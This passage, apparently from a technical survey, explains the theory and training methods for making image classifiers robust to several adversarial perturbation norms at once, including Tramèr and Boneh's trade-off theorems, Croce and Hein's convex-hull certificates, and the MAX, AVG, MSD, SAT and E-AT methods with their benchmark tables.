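To represent such movements, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features on a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them achieves nothing by itself. The strong feature is now a normal draw with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. Theorem 2 states that the average of the error rates under ℓ∞ attacks with budget 2η and under these movements is at least

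$$\tfrac12 - O(1/\sqrt{N}),$$

so the two perturbation types come closer to excluding each other as the attacker gets more positions to choose from.

The ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features as before. The spatial attacker has a harder job, because no movement changes any value. The proof gets round this with an exchange. Weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so among several dozen of them there is usually one with a value close to −y. The attacker moves that one into the strong feature's place and hides the real strong feature among the others, where a value near y attracts no attention. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the result differs from genuine data with a reversed strong feature by a total variation distance of order 1/√N. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so no classifier can exploit more than that.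 (The last line of the printed proof has a minus sign where a plus belongs, which doesn't affect the theorem.)

Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% under the ℓ∞ attack, and a different one does under the translations. Any single classifier has an average error of roughly 42.5% or more, according to a numerical estimate from 100,000 samples.

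### Attackers who mix perturbation types

Tramèr and Boneh's affine attacker blends two perturbation types on the same image. The attacker chooses a β between 0 and 1 and adds a perturbation of the first type, scaled to a fraction β of its budget, to one of the second type, scaled to a fraction 1 − β of its budget.

For a linear classifier and two ℓp balls, mixing gains nothing (Claim 3). The classifier's score is w·x + b, so a mixed perturbation changes it by

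$$\beta\, (w\cdot r_1) + (1-\beta)\,(w\cdot r_2),$$

which is a weighted average of what the two perturbations achieve separately. If the best ℓ∞ perturbation lowers the score by 5 and the best ℓ1 perturbation lowers it by 3, every mixture lowers it by something between 3 and 5. The result extends to networks that behave linearly near each image.

A non-linear classifier can lose a great deal to mixing. Tramèr and Boneh construct a case from the same task with η = 2/√d, an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3. The classifier takes the sign of

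$$3\cdot\text{sign}(x_0) + \frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i .$$

Taking the sign of x₀ before adding it limits the damage, because once an ℓ1 attacker has flipped that sign, pushing x₀ further does nothing and the rest of the budget has little effect on the weak features. With 10,000 weak features, this classifier is right on about two thirds of inputs under the union of the two attacks. The affine attacker uses a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₀ to zero and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

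Mixing an ℓ∞ change with a movement can be stronger than either attack alone, even against a linear classifier. Theorem 4 covers linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and x₀ the largest. Suppose a correctly classified input has a score of 1.1, and the best ℓ∞ change and the best movement each lower it by 1, so neither attack succeeds alone. If the best movement is short, the attacker can make it with a small fraction of the movement budget and keep most of the ℓ∞ budget for pixel changes. With N = 49, the movement needs only 2 of the 49 positions, so the attacker keeps 96% of the ℓ∞ budget and the score falls to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86. The mixture is stronger because a movement may do just as much harm with a smaller budget, whereas the harm from an ℓp change always shrinks in proportion to its budget.

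Theorem 4 shows that the affine attacker does strictly better, but not by how much. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) showed that when an attacker composes the two types, no linear classifier achieves more than trivial accuracy in a simple statistical setting of their own.

Tramèr and Boneh tried mixed attacks on networks they had trained with MAX. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.1% under the union of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks to 58.0% under mixtures of the two. The same comparison for ℓ∞ attacks and movements such as rotations showed a drop from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The linear analysis predicts this pattern, which suggests that union accuracy is a reasonable summary for ℓp norms but too optimistic when the attacks include rotations.

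### How ℓ1 and ℓ∞ guarantees cover the norms between them

The linearity that makes mixing harmless in Claim 3 also helps the defender. For two ℓp balls, the affine attacker can choose any perturbation in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of their points. A linear classifier that withstands every perturbation in the ℓ1 ball and every one in the ℓ∞ ball therefore withstands everything in the hull, which is much larger than the two balls together.

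Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated how much more. The shortest perturbation outside the hull, measured in the ℓp norm, has size

$$\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q = 1,$$

where α now stands for the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For the ℓ2 norm this is very close to √(ε₁ε∞). With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 8/255, the formula gives 0.61. The two balls without their hull reach only to 0.22, as the first section showed. The hull therefore contains the whole ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, which the two balls alone do not. For a linear classifier at these budgets, then, robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks already includes robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

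The two figures differ because a different perturbation sets the limit for each. The shortest perturbation that leaves both balls is mostly a scaled-down ℓ∞ change, so it lies well inside the hull. To leave the hull, the attacker has to change about 382 values by roughly 8/255 each, which uses up both budgets. The hull figure doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with the same two budgets, the reach of the separate balls drops to 0.044, while the hull's stays at 0.61.

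Many deep networks are piecewise linear. A ReLU network, whose units output max(0, z), divides the space of images into regions with flat boundaries and computes a single linear function (plus a constant) within each one. The network's decision on an image can change only beyond the nearest boundary, which is either the edge of the image's region or the surface where another class's score overtakes the correct one. Let ρ₁ and ρ∞ be the distances from the image to the nearest such boundary in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. Croce and Hein prove that no ℓp change smaller than the hull formula's value, with ρ₁ and ρ∞ in place of the budgets, can alter a correct prediction.

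As a small example, take an image with two values and a boundary whose equation has coefficients (3, 1) and equals 6 at the image. The ℓ∞ distance is 6/(3 + 1) = 1.5 and the ℓ1 distance is 6/3 = 2. The formula turns these two numbers into an ℓ2 guarantee of

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1.333 - 0.333 + 0.111}} \approx 1.90,$$

which in this case is exactly the Euclidean distance, 6/√10.

In ordinary networks the regions around images are tiny, and so are the guarantees. Croce and Hein's training method, MMR-Universal, enlarges them by adding a penalty to the loss. For a boundary at ℓ1 distance D₁ and ℓ∞ distance D∞ from a training image, the penalty is

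$$\lambda_1 \max\!\big(0,\, 1 - D_1/\gamma_1\big) + \lambda_\infty \max\!\big(0,\, 1 - D_\infty/\gamma_\infty\big).$$

The penalty is zero once the boundary is at least γ₁ away in ℓ1 distance and γ∞ away in ℓ∞ distance, and it grows as the boundary gets closer. Training averages the penalty over the nearest region boundaries and adds a similar average over all the decision boundaries. The number of region boundaries included starts at 20% of the number of hidden units and gradually falls to 5%. No ℓ2 term is needed because the hull formula covers the norms in between. The same reasoning suggests fine-tuning existing networks on the two extreme norms only, as a later section discusses.

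Croce and Hein then certified the trained networks. A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a particular image alters the prediction, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The table gives union accuracies on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and clean accuracies on the full test set.

| Training | Clean | Union, under attack | Union, certified |
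|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, all three norms (MAX) | 64.6% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Certified training, ℓ∞ only | 61.1% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| Region enlargement, ℓ2 only | 59.1% | 27.1% | 2.0% |
| MMR-Universal | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% |

For MMR-Universal the two bounds are close, placing its true union accuracy between 35.4% and 36.2%. The network with certified ℓ∞ training has certificates for 52.0% of images under ℓ∞ attacks and for none under ℓ1 attacks. About half its predictions still survived every attack that Croce and Hein tried, so the lack of ℓ1 certificates means only that nobody could prove those predictions safe.

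These results are for small budgets (ε₁ = 2, ε₂ = 0.1 and ε∞ = 2/255) and a small network with two convolutional layers. On MNIST, MMR-Universal reached 79.2% certified union accuracy at ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = 0.3 and ε∞ = 0.1.

The hull result is compatible with Theorem 1 because it assumes a network that already resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Such a network may not exist for a given dataset, and Theorem 1 shows that none exists for the artificial task. Where the hull extends far enough, the result shows that ℓ2 adds no further conflict for a classifier that is linear over the relevant range.

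### Later certified training

Most certification research considers one norm at a time, usually ℓ2. *Position* (2025), a critique of how much security such certificates provide, warns that they can create unfounded confidence when the attacker uses a different norm from the certified one, and argues for covering more threat models at once.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) introduces a framework called CURE for this purpose. It builds on interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every unit's output, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The prediction is certified when the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of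 every other class. The ranges always contain the true values but can be much wider than necessary, because the calculation does not track how the units depend on each other.

CURE first runs an attack inside a slightly shrunken ball, then propagates a small box of ranges around the image that the attack found. Its MAX version does this for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and trains on the larger loss. Jiang and colleagues also add bound alignment and gradient projection. For images that the network already certifies under one norm, bound alignment penalises differences between the score margins under the two norms, to reduce the number of images that are safe under one norm but not the other. Gradient projection adds part of the weight update from ordinary training in layers where that update points in a similar direction to the certified update.

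The CIFAR-10 results below are certified accuracies at ε∞ = 8/255, ε2 = 0.5 and ε₁ = 1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| MAX with alignment | 50.2% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 27.9% | 23.6% |
| MAX with alignment and projection | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
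| ℓ∞ model, fine-tuned with alignment | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 29.3%, up from 3.5% for ℓ∞ training alone. The "25.8%" in the abstract is the difference between these two numbers. The extra techniques don't always help. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training half of each batch against ℓ2 and half against ℓ∞ gave 23.5%, slightly more than the 22.4% with alignment and projection.

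The ℓ1 budget, ε₁ = 1, is only a twelfth of the usual one. With ε∞ = 8/255, the hull formula then gives an ℓ2 reach of 0.18, far short of the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 norm therefore needs its own training, and the conflict in the table is mainly between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Jiang and colleagues left ℓ1 out of training because ℓ1 certification has looser bounds, takes more computation and has less mature tools.

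The network with alignment and projection has lower certified accuracy than the single-norm models, by 2.1 points under ℓ∞ and 28.4 points under ℓ2. The ℓ2 drop is not a reliable measure of the trade-off between norms, because CURE encloses ℓ2 perturbations in a box, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge makes the bounds less precise. An input may therefore lose its certificate because the bound is loose, even if no attack succeeds.

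### What the theorems leave open

In the artificial task, the two attackers between them can reverse everything that indicates the label. This is not supposed to be possible with photographs. If the budgets for images are as small as researchers intend, a person would label every attacked image correctly, so a classifier with high union accuracy is possible in principle.

The proof of Theorem 1 also requires attacked inputs from opposite classes to coincide. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck differ by 0.1 at each of their 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ attacker can close 0.0314 of each gap. An ℓ1 attacker working from the other picture would have to close the remaining 0.0686, which takes a total change of 3,072 × 0.0686 ≈ 211, but the limit is 12. Pictures of different objects usually differ by more than 0.1, so the proof as written rarely applies to them.

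Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistics of images, and that these statistics share some properties with the artificial features. If so, the theorems describe what networks tend to learn, and a network that learned better features could avoid the trade-off.

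The measured conflict is also much smaller than the theoretical one. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 specialists scored 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks with a budget of about 7.8. Without any trade-off, a single network could have reached a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, and the MAX network reached 61.1%. About 6% of images were classified correctly under one of the two attacks but not the other. In the artificial task, this is true of every input for a classifier that relies on x₀ alone. The figures would change under the stronger ℓ1 attacks available since 2021, and a gap of five points at these budgets is little evidence of the gap at larger ones.

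Some of the gap may come from adversarial training failing to find a better solution, rather than from a conflict between perturbation types. When an attacker rotates or shifts a CIFAR-10 image, black pixels fill the empty space at the edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a simple rule could send images with these pixels to a specialist for rotations and shifts, and all others to an ℓ∞ specialist. This would reach the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%. Their network trained on both attacks with AVG scored 73.0% on the same measure.

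## How is one model trained against the union of several perturbation types?

Union training requires finding the most damaging change to each training image anywhere in three overlapping l_p balls. MAX and AVG, which Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019, run a separate attack in each ball and differ only in how they use the results. Later methods merge the three attacks into one or run fewer of them.

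### MAX and AVG

Let δᵢ,ₚ be the change to image i that the attack for norm p finds. The two methods choose the weights θ by

$$\text{MAX:}\;\; \min_\theta \sum_i \max_{p} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_{i,p}, y_i), \qquad \text{AVG:}\;\; \min_\theta \sum_i \tfrac13 \sum_{p} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_{i,p}, y_i),$$

with p running over 1, 2 and ∞. If L were 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the first sum would count union errors and the second would count average errors. MAX therefore aims at union accuracy and AVG at average accuracy.

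L is usually cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Suppose the three attacks reduce that probability to 0.05 under ℓ∞, 0.30 under ℓ2 and 0.10 under ℓ1. The losses are then 3.00, 1.20 and 2.30. MAX trains only on the ℓ∞ version of the image, while AVG trains on all three, with a mean loss of 2.17.

MAX can pick the wrong attack because it compares cross-entropy losses, and the attack with the higher loss is not always the one that causes an error. Suppose an ℓ1 attack on an image of a cat leaves a probability of 0.37 on "cat" and 0.40 on "dog". The network misclassifies the image, with a loss of 0.99. An ℓ∞ attack on the same image leaves 0.33 on "cat" and at most 0.30 on any other class. The prediction is still correct, but the loss is 1.11, so MAX trains on the ℓ∞ example and skips the misclassified ℓ1 example.

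A bigger problem is that one norm can supply most of the training examples. Croce and Hein logged which attack had the highest loss during MAX training on CIFAR-10. It was usually ℓ∞, sometimes ℓ1 (three to four times less often), and almost never ℓ2. An attack can have the highest loss because its budget allows more damage or because it searches better than the others. If the ℓ1 attack is weak, its losses stay low even on images where a stronger ℓ1 attack would fool the model. MAX then trains on other perturbations of those images, and the model stays vulnerable to the stronger ℓ1 attack.

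Maini and colleagues had to balance the norms partly by hand. On MNIST, they had to stop MAX training after the fourth epoch (pass through the training images) because further training favoured ℓ∞ robustness, and they gave the ℓ1 attack extra restarts to strengthen it. For AVG, they trained with an ℓ1 budget of 12 and tested at 10. On CIFAR-10, they got the best MAX and AVG models by reducing the ℓ2 training budget from 0.5 to 0.3.

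Because the norms share the same weights, an update that lowers the loss for one can also raise it for another. In a network with two weights, for example, the gradient of the ℓ∞ loss with respect to the weights might be (3, 1) and that of the ℓ1 loss (−2, 1). A MAX update that follows the ℓ∞ loss with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.01). To first order, that lowers the ℓ∞ loss by 0.10 and raises the ℓ1 loss by 0.05. AVG (over these two norms) follows the mean gradient, (0.5, 1), which at the same learning rate lowers the ℓ∞ loss by only 0.025 but leaves the ℓ1 loss unchanged.

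### SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack for training

Both methods need an ℓ1 attack fast enough to run on every batch. The exact ℓ1 step is too slow because it changes only one value at a time. Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE (sparse ℓ1 descent), a version of PGD that changes more values in each step. It ignores any value that is already at 0 or 1 and that the gradient would push out of range. From the rest, it selects the values with the largest gradients, for instance the top 1%, and moves each by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. The ℓ1 norm of the whole step equals the chosen step size.

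For a four-value image with gradient (10, −4, 2, 1) and a step size of 0.3, the exact ℓ1 step is (0.3, 0, 0, 0). If SLIDE selects the top half of the values, its step is (0.15, −0.15, 0, 0). On CIFAR-10, selecting the top 1% means changing about 31 values per step. Tramèr and Boneh found SLIDE competitive with EAD, a much slower optimisation-based attack. Maini and colleagues use a similar attack that picks the number of values at random between 5 and 20, because they saw less gradient masking when the number varied.

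These attacks made ℓ1 training computationally practical but not reliable. When Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against their ℓ1 attack alone, it reached 69.1% accuracy under that attack but only 7.9% under their full set of ℓ1 attacks. Surprisingly, their AVG network, which also trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, reached 54.0% on the same full set. In 2020, then, training against other norms as well gave better ℓ1 robustness than training against ℓ1 alone.

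Croce and Hein saw the same collapse in their own ℓ1 training and identified it as catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the training attack and little else. They suspect that an attack that changes a fixed number of values exposes the network to too narrow a part of the ℓ1 ball. Their own attack varies the number. In its ten-step training version, the first step changes about 154 values, and each later step changes two thirds as many as the best perturbation so far. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 60.3% accuracy under the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack. This result fits their explanation, but they did not test the effect of varying the number separately from the attack's other improvements.

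### Multi steepest descent

If each separate attack found the worst point in its ball, the best of the three would be the worst point in the union, and MAX would need no improvement. Real attacks stop short of that. Maini and colleagues argue that separate attacks are "myopic", since each one ignores the extra room that the other balls provide. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one perturbation and reconsiders the norm at every step:

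$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p\big) \;\text{ for each } p, \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \text{the } \delta_p^{(t+1)} \text{ with the highest loss.}$$

Here vₚ is the steepest step for norm p and Pₚ is the projection onto that norm's ball. The full procedure is:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current δ.
3. For each norm, take that norm's step and project the result onto that norm's ball. This gives three candidates.
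4. Run the network on all three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 50 rounds on CIFAR-10 or 100 on MNIST, then train on the final δ.

Here is one round on the four-value image, whose gradient is (10, −4, 2, 1), with Euclidean length 11. We assume the true rise in loss from a perturbation δ is 10δ₁ − 4δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄ − 40δ₁², so the loss curves downwards as the first value changes. The budgets are large enough that no candidate needs projecting, and the ℓ1 step changes two values.

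| Norm | Step size | Candidate | Rise predicted by the gradient | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| ℓ2 | 0.22 | (0.2, −0.08, 0.04, 0.02) | 2.42 | 0.82 |
| ℓ1 | 0.3 | (0.15, −0.15, 0, 0) | 2.10 | 1.20 |

MSD runs the network on all three candidates and keeps the ℓ∞ one, then computes the next gradient from there. It rejects the ℓ2 step, which would look best from the gradient alone, because that step overshoots on the first value. All three candidates share one gradient, so the only extra work per round is evaluating them.

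A combined attack can find a perturbation that separate attacks miss. For example, the loss might have two peaks inside the ℓ2 ball, a low one straight ahead and a high one off to the side. The ℓ2 attack climbs the low peak and stops. The ℓ∞ attack moves sideways, because taking signs changes the weakly sensitive values as much as the strongly sensitive ones, but it reaches the boundary of the ℓ∞ ball before it gets to the high peak. MAX keeps whichever of these two results has the higher loss. MSD can start with ℓ∞ steps and then use ℓ2 steps to go past that boundary, as long as each of those steps gives the highest loss among the options at that point.

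That condition is a limitation. MSD chooses greedily, so it isn't guaranteed to reach a higher loss than the best separate attack. Switching norms can also undo earlier progress. If several ℓ1 steps have changed one value by 0.8, an ℓ∞ step on CIFAR-10 would clip that change to 0.03 and lose most of the gain.

### The 2020 results and what stronger attacks left of them

Maini and colleagues tested all three methods on 1,000 images per dataset with a broad set of attacks, most of them run with ten random restarts. The budgets were ε∞ = 0.03, ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12 on CIFAR-10, and ε∞ = 0.3, ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 10 on MNIST.

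| Dataset and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| MNIST, MAX | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST, AVG | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST, MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

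MSD's union accuracy is higher than that of the better of the two older methods, MAX and AVG, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 points on MNIST. Which of the two older methods is better depends on the dataset.

On MNIST, part of MSD's advantage comes from less gradient masking. The AVG network had 66.5% accuracy under the gradient-based ℓ1 attack but only 45.4% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, while the MSD network had 70.4% and 70.7%. The MSD network's first layer also had fewer of the threshold filters that cause the masking. MSD was also easier to tune than MAX. In a search over training settings on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy under four attacks, while only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% union accuracy.

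Stronger attacks have since lowered all these figures. Croce and Hein reported in 2021 that, on CIFAR-10, the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack cut the MSD network's ℓ1 accuracy from 53.0% to 46.5% and the AVG network's from 54.0% to 46.8%. SLIDE with ten restarts had left the MSD network at 51.7%. The older attacks missed adversarial examples that a better search could find. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gap, because the best gradient-free attack was much weaker than the gradient-based ones and left accuracy at 63.5%.

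Croce and Hein measured 41.4% union accuracy over all three norms for the same MSD network, down from 47.0%. They attribute the difference to their stronger evaluation, but some of it must come from their slightly larger ℓ∞ budget (8/255 instead of 0.03).

The MNIST figures fell further, with no change in the budgets. Under the full AutoAttack, MSD's union accuracy dropped from 58.4% to 48.7%, while MAX and AVG kept only about 20%, so MSD's lead grew. All three networks were least robust to ℓ1 attacks. Maini and colleagues had measured 65.2% for their MSD network when they used a smaller set of attacks and no restarts to match Tramèr and Boneh's tests. The reported robustness of what appears to be the same network thus varies by more than 16 percentage points, depending on who attacked it and how.

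### Fewer attacks per image

MAX and AVG run one full attack per norm, so they need more compute as the number of perturbation types grows. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) studied a much simpler scheme, stochastic adversarial training (SAT). For each batch, SAT picks one of the three norms at random and runs only that norm's attack.

If the three norms are equally likely, the expected loss of a SAT batch is the mean of the three losses, which is the AVG objective. SAT is therefore a noisier version of AVG that runs a third as many attacks, and it should reach about the same balance between norms. It does not give the worst norm extra weight. *RAMP* (2024), a later method for building multi-norm models from single-norm ones, similarly argues that defences using less compute fail to beat worst-case training because they do not always train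 on the strongest attack in the union.

Madaan and colleagues reported that SAT did not perform very well, and added two components to it to make a method called MNG-AC. The first is a generator that produces noise for the training images. Meta-learning adjusts the generator's weights according to how well the classifier does after training on that noise. The second is a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving different predictions on the clean, noisy and attacked versions of an image. When Croce and Hein applied the ℓ1 AutoAttack, MNG-AC's ℓ1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.0% to 51.9%, a smaller drop than MSD's.

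Sriramanan and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation needed for the attack by training with a single gradient step per image. One-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, since a network can learn to resist one predictable step without becoming robust. They therefore added a penalty based on the nuclear norm of a matrix. Each row of the matrix records how much the attack on one image in the batch changes each class score. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space in each of its principal directions.

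For two images and two classes, score changes of (3, 0) and (4, 0) give a nuclear norm of 5, because both changes lie along one direction. Changes of (3, 0) and (0, 4) give 3 + 4 = 7, although the squared changes add up to 25 in both cases. The penalty discourages large changes in the scores, especially changes in many different directions across the batch.

### The methods retrained side by side

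The published networks differ in their training details, so Croce and Hein retrained the main methods on CIFAR-10 with the usual budgets. The per-norm columns below are for a WideResNet-28-10. Croce and Hein did not retrain MNG-AC on the smaller network.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Union, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 80.5% | 45.9% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 45.7% | 40.4% |
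| MNG-AC | 81.3% | 43.5% | 66.9% | 57.6% | 43.3% | – |
| AVG | 82.5% | 45.4% | 68.0% | 55.0% | 45.1% | 40.1% |
| MAX | 79.9% | 48.4% | 65.3% | 50.2% | 47.4% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 80.6% | 48.0% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 46.9% | 43.9% |

With careful training of both methods, MSD's combined attack no longer has a detectable advantage over MAX on CIFAR-10 in these experiments. The two differ by 0.5 points on the larger network and 0.1 on the smaller one, which is within the variation between runs. The poor MAX result of 2020 was therefore due more to how that network was trained than to MAX itself.

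SAT matches AVG on both networks, as the argument about expected loss predicts. SAT has a slight advantage in this comparison because it was trained with Croce and Hein's stronger ℓ1 attack, while AVG, MAX and MSD were trained with the older ℓ1 attacks. MNG-AC has the highest ℓ1 accuracy and the lowest union accuracy of the five. Croce and Hein ran its original code with the ℓ1 budget raised to 12 and the step size scaled to match, so other settings might give better results.

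The dominance of ℓ∞ in MAX does no harm on this dataset because union accuracy depends mostly on ℓ∞ accuracy. The two are within about one point of each other for every method in the table, so nearly every image classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack is also classified correctly under the others. MAX is therefore 3.0 points more accurate than AVG under the norm that limits the union, and its 4.8-point loss under ℓ1 has little effect. On MNIST, ℓ1 is the weak norm, so favoring ℓ∞ hurts. SAT averaged 53.9% there in Croce and Hein's runs, compared with 48.7% for the 2020 MSD network, although the stronger ℓ1 training attack probably explains part of the difference.

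None of the methods matches the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) argues that this is because a single model lacks the capacity to be highly robust to both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. If that were the main cause, a larger network should narrow the gap. The best union accuracy in the table is 4.1 points below the specialist's ℓ∞ accuracy for the ResNet-18 and 4.6 points below it for the WideResNet-28-10. The training schedule and loss also differ between the two networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no sign that size alone would close the gap.

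## Can a multi-norm model be made from models trained on a single norm?

A model trained on a single norm can often be turned into a multi-norm model quickly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further towards a new goal. Croce and Hein started with a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, whose union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.7%, and fine-tuned it against all three norms for three epochs. SAT, AVG, MAX and MSD each raised its union accuracy to between 40.6% and 42.6%. The same methods reached 40.1% to 44.0% after 80 epochs of training from random weights. Other methods average the weights of several specialists, search along a curve between two of them, or let networks learn from one another. All these methods produce a single network that takes no more compute to run than a specialist.

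### Fine-tuning on the two extreme norms

MAX and AVG still run three attacks per image during fine-tuning. Croce and Hein's own method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), runs only one. It leaves out ℓ2 because of the convex-hull result, by which a linear classifier that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks at the usual budgets also resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.61. For each batch, the training program picks either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attack, with probability

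$$P(p) = \frac{\text{rerr}_p}{\text{rerr}_1+\text{rerr}_\infty}, \qquad p\in\{1,\infty\}.$$

Here rerrₚ is the running share of training images that the network misclassifies under attack p, reset each epoch. These errors come from batches that have already been attacked in training, so the rule needs no extra attacks. If the training errors matched the test errors of the ResNet-18 above (92.3% under ℓ1 and 51.9% under ℓ∞), the program would pick ℓ1 for 64% of batches at first. By the end of fine-tuning the two errors are close, so it picks each attack about equally often.

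The adaptive rule matters less than the choice of norms. When fine-tuning the ℓ∞ specialist, picking the two attacks with equal probability gave the same union accuracy as the adaptive rule, 42.2%. When fine-tuning an ℓ1 specialist, the adaptive rule raised union accuracy by 0.7 points over equal probability.

Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy before and after E-AT, which ran for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The ImageNet budgets are ε∞ = 4/255, ε2 = 2 and ε1 = 255. For these budgets, the hull formula gives an ℓ2 reach of almost exactly 2.

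| Starting model | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 88.7 → 86.2% | 50.9 → 46.0% | 59.4 → 70.1% | 5.0 → 49.2% | 5.0 → 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 91.5 → 87.8% | 29.7 → 43.1% | 70.3 → 70.8% | 27.0 → 50.2% | 23.0 → 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ℓ1 | 87.1 → 83.5% | 22.0 → 40.3% | 64.8 → 68.1% | 60.3 → 55.7% | 22.0 → 40.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.4 → 66.6% | 0.0 → 29.9% | 0.0 → 50.1% | 0.0 → 38.5% | 0.0 → 29.8% |
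| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 62.9 → 58.0% | 29.8 → 27.3% | 17.7 → 41.1% | 0.0 → 24.0% | 0.0 → 21.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 58.7 → 56.7% | 25.0 → 26.7% | 40.5 → 41.0% | 14.0 → 25.4% | 13.5 → 23.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S transformer, ℓ∞ | 72.8 → 68.0% | 41.7 → 36.4% | 45.3 → 51.3% | 2.7 → 28.4% | 2.7 → 26.7% |

Any robust specialist is a useful starting point, even one with no robustness to the missing norm. A network with ordinary training is a poor starting point, losing 27.8 points of clean accuracy in three epochs and reaching only 40.0% union accuracy after fifteen. The best specialist to start from depends on which norm limits union accuracy. On CIFAR-10 that is usually ℓ∞, and the ℓ∞ specialists end up with the highest union accuracy. On ImageNet it is ℓ1, and the ℓ2 ResNet-50 specialist, which starts with some ℓ1 robustness, overtakes the ℓ∞ one.

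The hull result holds exactly only for linear classifiers, so Croce and Hein checked whether deep networks behave the same way. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with several pairs of budgets, from ε∞ = 16/255 with ε1 = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 with ε1 = 24. For all of these pairs, the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius about 0.61. The union of the two balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.13 for the first pair and 0.44 for the last. The networks trained with the first and last pairs had similar curves of accuracy against ℓ2 budget, whereas the last should have resisted much larger ℓ2 changes if robustness extended no further than the union.

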